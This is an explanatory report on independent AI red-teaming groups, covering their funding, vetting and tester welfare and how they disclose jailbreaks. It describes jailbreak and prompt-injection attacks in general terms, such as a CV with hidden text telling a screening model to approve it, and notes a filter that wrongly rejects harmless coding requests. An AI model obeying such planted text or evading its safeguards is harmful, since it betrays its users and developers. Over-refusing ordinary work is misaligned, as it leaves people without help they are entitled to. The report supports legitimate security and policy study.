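# Independent AI red-teaming groups: how they organise, get paid by developers and disclose what they find

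## What independent AI red-teaming groups are and what they test

Independent AI red-teaming groups are teams and communities that attack AI models they did not build, to find weaknesses before hostile users do. Developers, the companies that train and offer the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also run their own red teams. A group is independent if its members are not employed by the developer whose model they attack, though many such groups take developers' money in other ways. They test the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Increasingly, they also test agents, systems in which a model browses the web, uses software and acts for its user.

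### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to keep a model from giving harmful help. Developers first train the model to decline certain requests. Many then add classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they flag as harmful. In a May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described classifiers that checked both what users typed and what the model answered, to block a narrow class of dangerous information. Developers also monitor use and limit access. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back worldwide in July 2026, after suspending it in June, it limited Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same base model, to a select group of US organisations.

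A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour, and others a wide range of harmful answers. When Anthropic proposed a severity scale in 2026, it noted that the field had no agreed way of describing the difference. A common rough distinction is between narrow jailbreaks, which work for one request or one kind of request, and universal jailbreaks, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) as working consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests.

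Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they expect serious misuse to take many queries. Anthropic assumed in its May 2025 report that someone trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon with a model's help would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Such a person would need a jailbreak that keeps working, because one that works once would help very little. Narrow jailbreaks can still have large consequences. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 under a US government order over what the company called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The think tank CNAS (2026) described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

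A prompt injection is an attack on the user of an AI agent, unlike a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get help that the developer has forbidden. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a forum post, hoping the agent will carry them out. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. An applicant has put hidden text in one of them telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply, although the applicant never had access to the recruiter's system. David C points out that the damage depends on what the agent can do. In the worst case, the attacker can use every tool the agent has. Training a model to decline dangerous requests offers little protection, since approving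 a candidate or forwarding an email is an ordinary request.

### Why a jailbreak is unlike a software bug

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from software security, whose idea of flaws and patches fits language models badly. The NCSC draws a comparison with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. On a badly built site, an attacker can type SQL into a form field, such as a box for a name, and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this completely by writing queries in a form that keeps commands and data apart, so that the database never treats the contents of the box as a command.

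A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page all reach it as the same kind of text, with no divide between instructions and data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that builders should limit what an agent can do when an injection succeeds. Jailbreaks are also hard to fix. A model declines dangerous requests because of patterns it learned in training, and these are spread across billions of numerical parameters, so there is often no single faulty line of code for an engineer to correct.

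The developer can train the model or a classifier against the attack, which makes it work less often but may not stop it entirely. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. He was writing about prompt injection, but the warning also applies to jailbreaks because they too consist of ordinary text. Pliny, the pseudonymous jailbreaker behind several of the groups described below, told VentureBeat (2024) that no developer had ever fully patched one of Pliny's jailbreaks and that a few retries or changed words would revive them. This was a boast, and the models it described have long since been replaced, but it shows why a tester may not trust a developer's claim that a jailbreak is fixed.

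A fix can also make a model less useful to honest users. To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported jailbreak, and according to The Decoder, the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Anthropic says the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and repair its flaws. People who defend computer systems ask for the same thing every day, so any filter strict enough to stop the attacker will also block some of them.

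A universal jailbreak found on one developer's model may also work on a competitor's, whereas a bug usually affects only one product. Disclose.io, a group that tracks the rules on reporting security flaws, therefore called universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs" in its newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

There is disagreement about how hard jailbreaks are to fix, which matters because a developer that thinks they can't be fixed has little reason to invite reports. Google has argued that dealing with them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both are outside testers with an interest in being heard, but some evidence supports them. In 2025 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads,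 tested GPT-5 with OpenAI before release and bypassed all its real-time safeguards, and OpenAI was able to mitigate the weakness before releasing the model, according to FAR.AI's update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. However, fixing one weakness is much easier than fixing all of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that safeguards had improved but that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

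### Who does the testing, and who pays

Outside testers fall into roughly five kinds: invitation-only collectives, open communities, competition platforms, non-profit testers and freelancers. The same person may belong to several.

BT6 is an invitation-only collective led by Pliny. On its web page, *Frontier AI Red Team*, it claims 27 active members and says it works for AI developers, other companies and governments, but it names no clients. If this is true, its money comes from the organisations whose systems it attacks. In Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview from December 2025, its leaders said that they turn work down, and described the group as committed to "radical transparency" and uninterested in jobs whose data it cannot publish. On its web page, however, the group promises clients "total discretion". The two can coexist, but a client or funder would want to know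 which applies to a given job.

Open communities let almost anyone in, and most of them are on Discord, a chat service where people set up their own servers. BASI, the largest community Pliny started, dates from May 2023 and claimed 40,000 members by late 2025. It began as a game in which friends challenged one another to extract the hidden instructions of customised chatbots. Members take part as a hobby, and those who earn money from jailbreaking earn it elsewhere. In 2024, for example, Pliny told VentureBeat about living on contract work that included some red teaming.

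Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh, runs the best-documented competition platform, the Arena, where people compete for prizes by trying to make models break their rules. Carnegie Mellon University professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded the company in 2023. Developers put up prize money. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest with prize money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and sometimes attack models without their guardrails.

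Gray Swan uses the attacks that people devise in its Arena contests, which are not its main product, to train Shade, an AI agent that attacks systems automatically, and Cygnal, a filter it sells to businesses, according to Forbes. Testers therefore supply training data to a security company as well as helping a developer. Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to the same article, which is relevant to any assessment of the company's independence. The usual figure for the Arena's size, about 15,000 people, needs careful interpretation because, as Kahn explains, it comes from the Arena's Discord channel. Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* describes them as security professionals, but the original Arena's best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne.

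FAR.AI belongs to the fourth kind, the non-profit testers. It says in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* that it tests models before release, advises developers and governments, and publishes rankings of how safe models are. Most of its known backers are philanthropic. It announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund. The AI Safety Fund has support from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of FAR.AI's money is therefore indirectly linked to the companies it ranks.

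Freelancers work for themselves, often alongside another job. Forbes reported that Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, entered more than 1,000 challenges on the Arena in just under a year and made $10,000, or less than $10 a challenge. Others test without pay. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the developer xAI on his own initiative in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

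### Three practices from software security

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report. It lets a company draw on the skills of hackers around the world without hiring them. Walshe observed in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*, that many organisations have adopted the practice, although much remains uncertain about how well it works even for ordinary software. OpenAI and Anthropic have applied it to AI safeguards. In September 2025 the NCSC and AISI called the two developers' new bounties a potentially useful strategy, by analogy with the effect of flaw reporting on software security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for CBRN jailbreaks are not fully open, since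 researchers have to be admitted and sign an NDA before submitting anything.

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the company, which gets a limited time to repair it (the embargo, traditionally a few months) before the researcher is free to publish. When a flaw affects several companies, a third party can manage the process. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this since 1988. It takes in reports, coordinates fixes among the companies concerned and publishes advisories once the fixes are in place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the arrangement a hard-won compromise between researchers and companies, and want the same for AI. It doesn't suit AI perfectly, because an embargo ends most naturally when the flaw is fixed, and the researcher and the company may disagree about whether a jailbreak has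 been fixed.

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw without waiting for a fix. Researchers do it to gain attention, to retaliate against a company that has treated them badly, or to force a quick repair. Pliny defended the practice to VentureBeat as a public service that does part of the developers' job for them. The case against full disclosure is stronger for jailbreaks than for many software bugs. Someone who reads about a bug often needs skill to turn it into a working attack, but a published jailbreak may already be one. In 2024, for example, anyone could paste Pliny's jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-4o into ChatGPT and use it until OpenAI patched it.

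### From pastime to paid work

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon made a public game of getting it to break its rules. Much of the early output was comic or mildly scandalous, such as pictures of pop stars drinking, but some of it included recipes for illegal drugs. Users gained prestige by jailbreaking new models quickly. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it at 2:29 p.m. VentureBeat compared the scene to the amateurs who had raced to unlock each new version of the iPhone's software more than a decade earlier.

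Academics were also studying these weaknesses. Fredrikson and Kolter had researched AI security for years. According to Forbes, in 2023 they found an attack that became known as the "mother of all jailbreaks", and it helped their new company, Gray Swan, win developers as customers. When Gray Swan opened the Arena in September 2024, contestants broke some open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but Fredrikson told Kahn that clever contestants could usually jailbreak those too within about a day.

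Over the next two years, developers made their models harder to break, and more money reached the people attacking them. By September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were offering bounties. That same year, FAR.AI won grants that it planned to use to double its research staff. In 2026, Gray Swan raised $40 million at a $200 million valuation. Bettridge followed a fairly common path. He began jailbreaking because he enjoyed watching models fail, and later came to see it as important work.

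In October 2026, when Gray Swan relaunched the Arena around prompt injection, Fredrikson said that companies now deploy agents where they once deployed chatbots, and that setting up a realistic attack on an agent takes far more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. Fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has had to work to keep its community from shrinking, and the new Arena offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and a way for the best performers to join paid testing. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become competent without years of experience.

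## Forming a group: members, vetting, rules and care for testers

### Who joins, and why

A new group will recruit largely from people who already break models in their spare time. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, most of them for pleasure, in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers began with the people who posted most about jailbreaking and asked each of them to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), a game designer, an artist and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviews were loosely structured and produced nearly 27 hours of video. Those who were willing shared their screens and explained what they were doing as they attacked a model.

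The study used grounded theory, a method in which researchers label passages of their interviews, sort the labels and build an explanation from them, instead of testing one they started with. This suits a subject that nobody has described before, but it can't show how common a motive is. Most of the 28 interviewees attacked models because they enjoyed it. One described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Many also worried about what the technology might do, and one wanted people to see that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not have his models under control. Many liked the attention they got online for a good jailbreak. Some already had jobs in red teaming or security research, and at least one hoped to be offered such a job.

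Interesting targets and public credit may hold a group together better than small payments. The people in the study took credit seriously. One blogger corrected the interviewers when they assumed he had invented the jailbreaks on his blog, because he had collected most of them from others. A group that sells its findings, or lets its best-known member announce them, needs a rule about whose name goes on them.

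Inie and colleagues define red teaming as non-malicious. Founders might find that more reassuring than they should, because the researchers sought out people who shared their attacks openly, and they concede that nobody was likely to tell them about a crime. They also did the interviews before OpenAI and Anthropic offered bounties for jailbreaks and before Gray Swan opened its Arena, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who come for prizes. What individuals have said since then fits the earlier findings. In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat about intensely disliking being told that something is off limits, and about enjoying each jailbreak as a victory over researchers with far greater resources. Bettridge, the Blizzard engineer who earned less than $10 a challenge on the Arena, probably wasn't motivated mainly by money either.

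### Open or by invitation

An open community attracts more people and more kinds of people. Attacking a model takes only ordinary language, so a useful idea can come from anyone. One participant in the Inie study compared exchanges among jailbreakers to improvised comedy, in which somebody posts something odd and others keep varying it.

BASI, Pliny's Discord community, grew out of exchanges like these. John V, who leads BT6 with Pliny, told Latent Space in December 2025 that BASI had about 40,000 members. One of the hosts wondered how many of them only read, and John V did not give a number. Discord counts everyone who has joined and not left, so the number who do any testing could be far smaller. John V described the members as a mix of people interested in jailbreaking, writing prompts and the academic study of attacks on machine learning. The server holds small competitions, and Pliny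 says people who learned to jailbreak there have come back to thank its founders.

Because the group is open, it can keep nothing to itself. According to John V, several AI security start-ups automatically copy BASI's messages and use them to build their products. This may well make some systems safer, but the members get neither pay nor credit for their work. Criminals can read the same messages. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a service that tracks attackers across online platforms, says that jailbreakers discover techniques on 4chan, an anonymous message board, develop them together on Discord and sell their wares on the messaging service Telegram.

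An organisation that tracks threats has some incentive to find many of them, and the article moves rather quickly from jailbreakers to people who steal data. It also acknowledges that breaking a developer's rules can be safe and legal. Still, the founder of an open server can't know what a member will do with a technique, so it makes sense to use the server for teaching and games, and to keep dangerous findings out of it until the developer has dealt with them.

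A closed group can accept secrets, such as access to an unreleased model, because its leaders know who the members are. But groups that invite their members tend to end up with people who resemble the founders. The Inie study recruited participants through one another, much as a closed group finds its members, and nearly all of them were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to talk. Such similarity is a problem for testing as well as for fairness. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers draw on their own experience, expertise and identity to find harmful behaviour, and people with similar lives will tend to overlook the same things.

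A founder can also run an open group and a closed one side by side, as Pliny and John V do with their server and collective. Gray Swan does much the same with its public and private contests. Leaders can see how people work and treat others in the open part before inviting them to anything confidential. Inie and colleagues also mention an invitation-only channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, for professional red teamers from any company. A group like that can't take on a contract, but it gives people at competing firms somewhere to talk.

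### Names, legal form and skills

Testers have good reasons to hide their names. Pliny knew of no clear law on jailbreaking in 2024 and told VentureBeat that it was "hard to know what exactly to be concerned about". The work can also look bad out of context. One participant in the Inie study talked of subjugating AI agents and later asked the researchers to keep the remark anonymous. Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers use a separate username or persona for red teaming, which may help them keep the work apart from the rest of their lives.

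A client can't check a pseudonymous tester's past employers, criminal record or ties to a competitor. Even trivial facts are hard to confirm. In the 2024 interview, Pliny claimed to have started jailbreaking about nine months earlier, but the same article dates the founding of Pliny's jailbreaking community to May 2023, a year before the interview. Pliny probably misremembered, but an outsider can't check. A reasonable compromise is for members to use pseudonyms in public while one officer of the group, or an outside lawyer, holds their legal names.

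Whether to register a company or a non-profit depends partly on what the group wants to do. A registered body can sign contracts, hold money and employ people, so its testers may get sick pay and health insurance. An informal group costs almost nothing to run and can turn down work without worrying about the payroll. BT6's leaders have another reason to avoid investors. John V told Latent Space that investors' demand for a return steers the industry in directions that don't always suit security research. One of the hosts, who invests in security companies, largely agreed and said that a company with investors has to do whatever gets it to the next round of funding. But a group that relies on contracts has to please its clients, so avoiding investors does not by itself make it independent.

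Founders also have to decide how many areas of expertise to claim. BT6, which has 27 people, lists twelve on its site, from prompt injection and deepfakes to robots, power grids and CBRN weapons. Such breadth is plausible for jailbreaking, which Pliny calls "99% intuition". Testing agents takes more engineering, and CBRN testing needs a chemist or a biologist, because a person who jailbreaks a model may be unable to tell whether its answer would work. A small group would probably do better to claim two or three areas and bring in experts for the rest.

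### BT6: admission, record and discretion

In December 2025, Latent Space reported that BT6 had 28 members, whom the group calls operators. BT6 had admitted them in two cohorts after vetting them for skill and integrity. The group's site later put the number at 27, and outsiders can't check either figure. Both leaders had their voices altered for the Latent Space interview, but they don't ask the same secrecy of their members. John V named several, including the security researcher Jason Haddix, and told listeners to look them up on Twitter and LinkedIn. A client can therefore check the backgrounds of some of the people who might do the work, but not that of Pliny, the only leader named on the site.

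Neither leader explained how the vetting works. Integrity is much harder to judge from outside than skill, which a jailbreaker can show through a public record or a live demonstration. A group could ask for references from companies that have received the applicant's reports, start newcomers on harmless targets, and require everyone to declare their employers and clients. BT6 has particular reason to require these declarations, because at least one of its members came from Pangea, a security company that CrowdStrike had just bought. A flaw that a member finds for one client might help that member's employer sell a defence to another. Admitting people in cohorts, as BT6 does, lets the leaders compare candidates and see how new members behave before admitting more.

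BT6 advertises more than 4,000 reported vulnerabilities, or about 150 per member, along with over 160 years of combined experience and more than 30 conference talks. All these figures are self-reported. The group doesn't say on its site who received the reports, how serious the flaws were or how many the recipients accepted. Some may be ordinary software bugs, since the group promotes its members' bug bounty experience, and some may be variants of one another. A prospective client would learn more from two or three named recipients willing to confirm that a report was useful.

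BT6's commitment to openness is hard to reconcile with its promise of "total discretion". The group has a rule against work it can't publish, but John V told Latent Space that it doesn't always follow this rule and is "open source up until we can't be". When a contract forbids BT6 to talk about a job, the group asks the client to publish the data, and some clients then withdraw the offer. But if keeping to the rule would mean losing a chance to test the newest technology, BT6 takes the job.

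The two promises are therefore compatible only if a contract can override the commitment to openness. The promise of discretion may, however, cover only a client's enquiry, since it appears next to the contact address and an offer of encrypted channels. A developer can easily accept a contract that overrides openness, but someone who funds BT6 because it publishes has more reason to worry, because an outsider can't tell how much of its work stays secret. The group could address this with little effort by reporting each year how many jobs it took and how many of those it may not discuss.

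Pliny, a leader of BT6, told Latent Space that connecting guardrails with safety is a waste of time, and that BT6 tries to avoid contracts that involve the "lobotomization" or personality of a model. BT6 prefers to recommend fixes in the software around the model. This may be ideal for a company worried that its agent will leak customers' card numbers, but a developer that wants its model to decline dangerous requests more reliably might want a different tester. If BT6 tells a regulator that a safeguard is worthless, the regulator should bear in mind that Pliny held this view of safeguards in general before the test began.

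### What the work does to testers

Testers come up with the worst requests a person might make of an AI system, then read or view its output. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have both done red teaming, described its "deep emotional toll" in the Boston Globe in January 2024, including a dead face they expected to remember for far too long. Pendse and colleagues, most of them at Northwestern University, open their paper with this account and argue that the harm to testers' mental health is a workplace safety issue.

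Pendse and colleagues start with content moderators, who review what users post on social media. Moderators can suffer insomnia, anxiety and intrusive thoughts, and those who see distressing material more often tend to be more distressed. A red teamer sees similar material but also plays the attacker and creates such material. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor" and expect it to cause a different kind of harm. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the guilt and shame people feel after doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates their moral beliefs. American veterans who had killed someone in war showed more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen.

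Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment by Slater and others to answer the objection that nobody gets hurt when a tester talks a chatbot into writing something vile. The experiment restaged Stanley Milgram's obedience study in virtual reality. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner whenever she answered wrongly, and their bodies showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still measurable, when the learner communicated only through text, which is the closest case to a chatbot. The experiment makes it plausible that simulated cruelty is unpleasant to carry out, but it doesn't establish lasting harm, which is what an employer would need to worry about.

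Direct evidence on how the work affects red teamers is scarce and mixed. Zhang and colleagues, whose study Pendse and colleagues draw on heavily, found that some red teamers reported guilt, poor sleep and constant alertness to danger, and felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. But red teamers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues noted in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) that there was little empirical research on the question. Nobody knows how common serious harm is, and it surely depends on the assignment. Some testers have to spend their days writing as a white supremacist would, while others try to get a customised chatbot to reveal its instructions, which is more like solving a puzzle.

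Pendse and colleagues propose protections for testers drawn from other occupations. Actors who play violent characters "de-role" afterwards by doing something to mark their return to being themselves, and then talk with others about how the part felt. Testers, who often work from home, could use a separate computer profile and chat application for red teaming. Journalists who handle footage of atrocities think of exposure as a dose of radiation, and learn to recognise their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines. Some moderators shrink the images and mute the sound.

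There is little evidence on how well any of these measures works for red teamers, but research on moderators suggests where to start. Spence and colleagues found that moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed, and that distress was also lower where mental health services were available. Whether moderators used the services made no significant difference. These are correlations, and people who feel better may simply talk more. In other studies, moderators said they avoided counsellors because they feared traumatising the counsellors or suspected that what they said would get back to their employer. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend paid peer supporters, and counsellors who are clearly separate from the company.

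Much of this advice assumes an employer, which many independent testers don't have. Contractors often get no health cover from the developers they test for, and nobody is obliged to support a hobbyist on a Discord server. A small group can still, at little cost, talk with testers after a bad session, vary what each person works on, and let members decline a subject without giving a reason. It can also tell testers what changed because of their work, which moderators found especially motivating. The group can do this only if the developer tells it what changed, and xAI sent Barton-Cooper only automated replies.

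Non-disclosure agreements can add to the isolation, because testers may think they cover everything about the job, including how it felt. Pendse and colleagues believe these agreements usually cover the flaws testers find and may leave them free to discuss their feelings, even with people at other companies, though testers should read their contract before relying on this. They also suggest a professional body modelled on SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, that could bargain for debriefing time and arrange health insurance for people on short contracts.

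Developers have a selfish reason to pay for some of this care. Red teaming requires creativity, which prolonged stress that people can't control tends to reduce. An exhausted tester may well find fewer flaws, though Pendse and colleagues leave this question to future research.

### One famous member, and nobody to answer for the group

Much of BT6's reputation depends on Pliny. The group introduces itself on its site by citing Pliny's record of breaking new models, and John V compared Pliny to King Arthur and the other members to the knights of the round table. Such fame attracts recruits and clients, but it makes the group heavily dependent on one person. If Pliny lost interest, lost access to the models or quarrelled with the main developers, BT6 might lose clients who had hired it for Pliny. Other members can reduce this risk by signing reports, dealing with clients themselves and sharing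 control of the accounts.

A group is also harder to hold accountable when its leader is both indispensable and anonymous. If a member leaked an unfixed flaw in a client's unreleased model, the client would want to know whom to hold responsible, but BT6's site gives an email address and names no company or officer. A member with a complaint about one of the leaders would have the same problem.

Open communities have the same trouble with what their members post. In 2024, VentureBeat asked Pliny about AI-made pictures of Taylor Swift drinking that people had shared on BASI, at a time of public anger over deepfakes of her. Pliny replied by asking whether the responsibility lay with the person who wrote the prompt, the company that made the model or the model itself, but didn't mention the person who runs the server. A group that wants developers to trust it with unreleased models should have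 at least one officer who, under a real name, accepts responsibility for what members post.

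## Sharing techniques inside and outside the group

### Four options when an attack works

A tester who finds a technique that works can keep it private, share it with other members, describe it in general terms or post it in full. A group can publish a technique later if it first holds it back, but it can't recall a prompt that outsiders have copied. So it makes sense to start with a cautious option and agree beforehand who may decide to move to a more open one.

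A tester who keeps a technique secret can reuse it on the next model or in the next paid contest. But this puts the public at risk, because a criminal may find the same weakness while the developer is unaware of it. Reporting the technique to the developer in confidence reduces that risk but doesn't help learners, rival testers or other developers.

Sharing a technique within the group helps newcomers learn and lets other members check whether it works on other models. Most of the risk falls on the finder, since another member might claim the discovery, sell it or leak it. A dated internal log would settle many arguments over credit. How private the sharing is depends on the group. BT6 has fewer than 30 members by its own count, so its leaders could probably work out who had leaked something. Sharing a technique on an open server with thousands of members is much the same as publishing it.

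A general description gives the kind of weakness, the model affected and how serious the answers were, but leaves out the wording of the prompts. Developers learn roughly where to look and the tester gets some credit, although nobody can check the claim. The risk is that a skilled reader, whether a rival or a criminal, can rebuild the technique from the outline. In June 2026, about a day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Pliny claimed on X to have bypassed its safeguards and outlined the kinds of technique used. *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), an article on the Argentine news site Infobae, soon repeated the outline for general readers.

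Posting a technique in full lets learners see how it works, rivals build on it, and every developer test its own models against it. It also gives the technique to criminals, which puts the people they might harm at risk. The tester may lose an account. Honest users of the model can also suffer, as they did when the US government ordered Fable 5 off the market. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon had found the bypass, which Techzine considered minor at most, and users went without the model for three weeks. Amazon is not a jailbreaking community, but the episode suggests that people can lose access to a model over even a modest bypass if it alarms a government.

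### Where testers share

Anyone can find and copy prompts from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. Pliny maintains one for prompt templates. An earlier website, JailbreakChat, ranked prompts using votes. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how to detect jailbreaks as they change, people uploaded prompts to the site, which checked them briefly before adding them. Logged-in users voted on whether each prompt worked and could change their votes later, so a prompt that had stopped working could fall in the ranking.

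Discord is better suited to unfinished ideas, because testers can try a prompt, report what happened and suggest changes within minutes. Reddit used to serve a similar purpose in public. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with over 229,000 users, in December 2025, and that many of its users were moving to Discord. The ban probably made techniques harder for developers to follow, since anyone could read the forum but joining a Discord server requires an invitation link.

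Posting a jailbreak on X the day a developer releases a model attracts a lot of attention, and the timestamp shows who was first. However, PiunikaWeb reported that X's new terms, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, prohibited jailbreaking and allowed X to close offenders' accounts. Pliny was still announcing jailbreaks there in June 2026.

Some testers teach paid classes. A teacher who asks for real names has a better idea of who is learning than the owner of an open server does, but a fee shows only that a student can pay. Charging also gives the teacher a reason to keep the newest techniques out of free channels. Write-ups after competitions are probably the safest way to publish details, because the developer has usually received the winning attacks before anyone explains them. Contestants in private contests may need permission to publish under their NDA.

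### How jailbreaks spread in ChatGPT's first year

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed record of this sharing, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites. It identified 1,405 of these prompts as jailbreaks, relying largely on users' own labels. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 continued for more than 100 days. The most active of those 28 refined and shared 36 jailbreaks across three Discord servers.

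The researchers also report 131 jailbreak "communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. They counted the character changes needed to turn each jailbreak into each of the others, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters in the resulting network. About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average. The larger ones lasted 208 days and reached seven sources, perhaps because people pass on and adapt what works.

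Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, people increasingly posted straight to websites, which supplied about three quarters of the jailbreaks in the following months. One cluster took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the comments, the researchers found users asking one another not to repost the prompts in public, to avoid detection. An informal rule like this may delay the spread of a group's prompts by a few months, but it didn't keep these ones from spreading.

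Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the jailbreaks on forbidden questions. They worked on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, about 69% of the time on average. The earliest of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI's November 2023 update cut the success rate of roughly 71% of the prompts to below 10%, although small changes in wording restored much of the effectiveness of the best ones. The study probably missed the most careful testers, because the researchers looked for large Discord servers with channels for collecting prompts.

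### What researchers have measured since 2025

Published jailbreaks seem to have become much less useful. For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues gathered 198 distinct prompts from online communities between January and May 2025. Of these, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from security forums. They rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tested these versions on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2% of attempts produced harmful content, ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

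That 2% is not directly comparable with the 69% from 2023. Many of the 71 rewritings may have spoiled prompts that worked in their original form, and another 45% of attempts got ambiguous or partly compliant answers. Gasmi and colleagues also conclude that truly severe threats are rare in community forums, since no prompt scored above 47 on their 100-point risk scale. But a prompt's potential harm makes up only a third of the score, and the rest depends on its sophistication and popularity. A crude, little-known prompt that drew out something very dangerous would therefore score low.

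Better evidence comes from people who want to use jailbreaks for crime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and read 3,202 discussion threads closely. Forum users often asked for jailbreaks and shared them, but after late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days to a week. Hughes and colleagues are generally critical of AI companies' claims, but they call this compelling evidence that safeguards make large-scale misuse by beginners harder.

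Some criminals on the forums switched to jailbreaks for open models, which people can download and run on their own computers, even though these models were slower and much less capable than the leading commercial ones. Jailbreaks for open models don't expire, because a developer can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded. When a tester publishes one, the effect therefore lasts longer than that of publishing a jailbreak for ChatGPT, and it will matter more as open models improve.

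### The arguments over posting in full

Supporters of open sharing argue that defenders learn from it, and researchers have used public collections such as JailbreakChat to study how to detect attacks. Publishing a prompt also lets anyone with access to the same model check whether it works, whereas nobody outside BT6 can confirm its figure of 4,000 vulnerabilities. The finder gets public credit too, which matters to people who work mainly for recognition.

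Publication can also get a response when a private report doesn't. Infobae, citing Time magazine, says that Pliny began sharing techniques publicly after several companies had ignored private warnings. This is Pliny's account, but academics have had similar trouble. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to five organisations, including OpenAI, but only LMSYS had acknowledged them by the time they submitted their paper. Developers that dislike public jailbreaks could start by responding to private reports.

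The main argument against posting techniques in full is that criminals will use them, and some have tried. A Google report from January 2025, covered by Computer Weekly, described a "handful" of cases in which attackers pasted well-known jailbreak prompts into its Gemini model. In one case, an organised hacking group got some harmless code before Gemini refused a further request. Criminals have also resold free material. Hughes and colleagues quote forum users who claimed to have built a much-publicised chatbot for crime. In 2024 these users said it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak.

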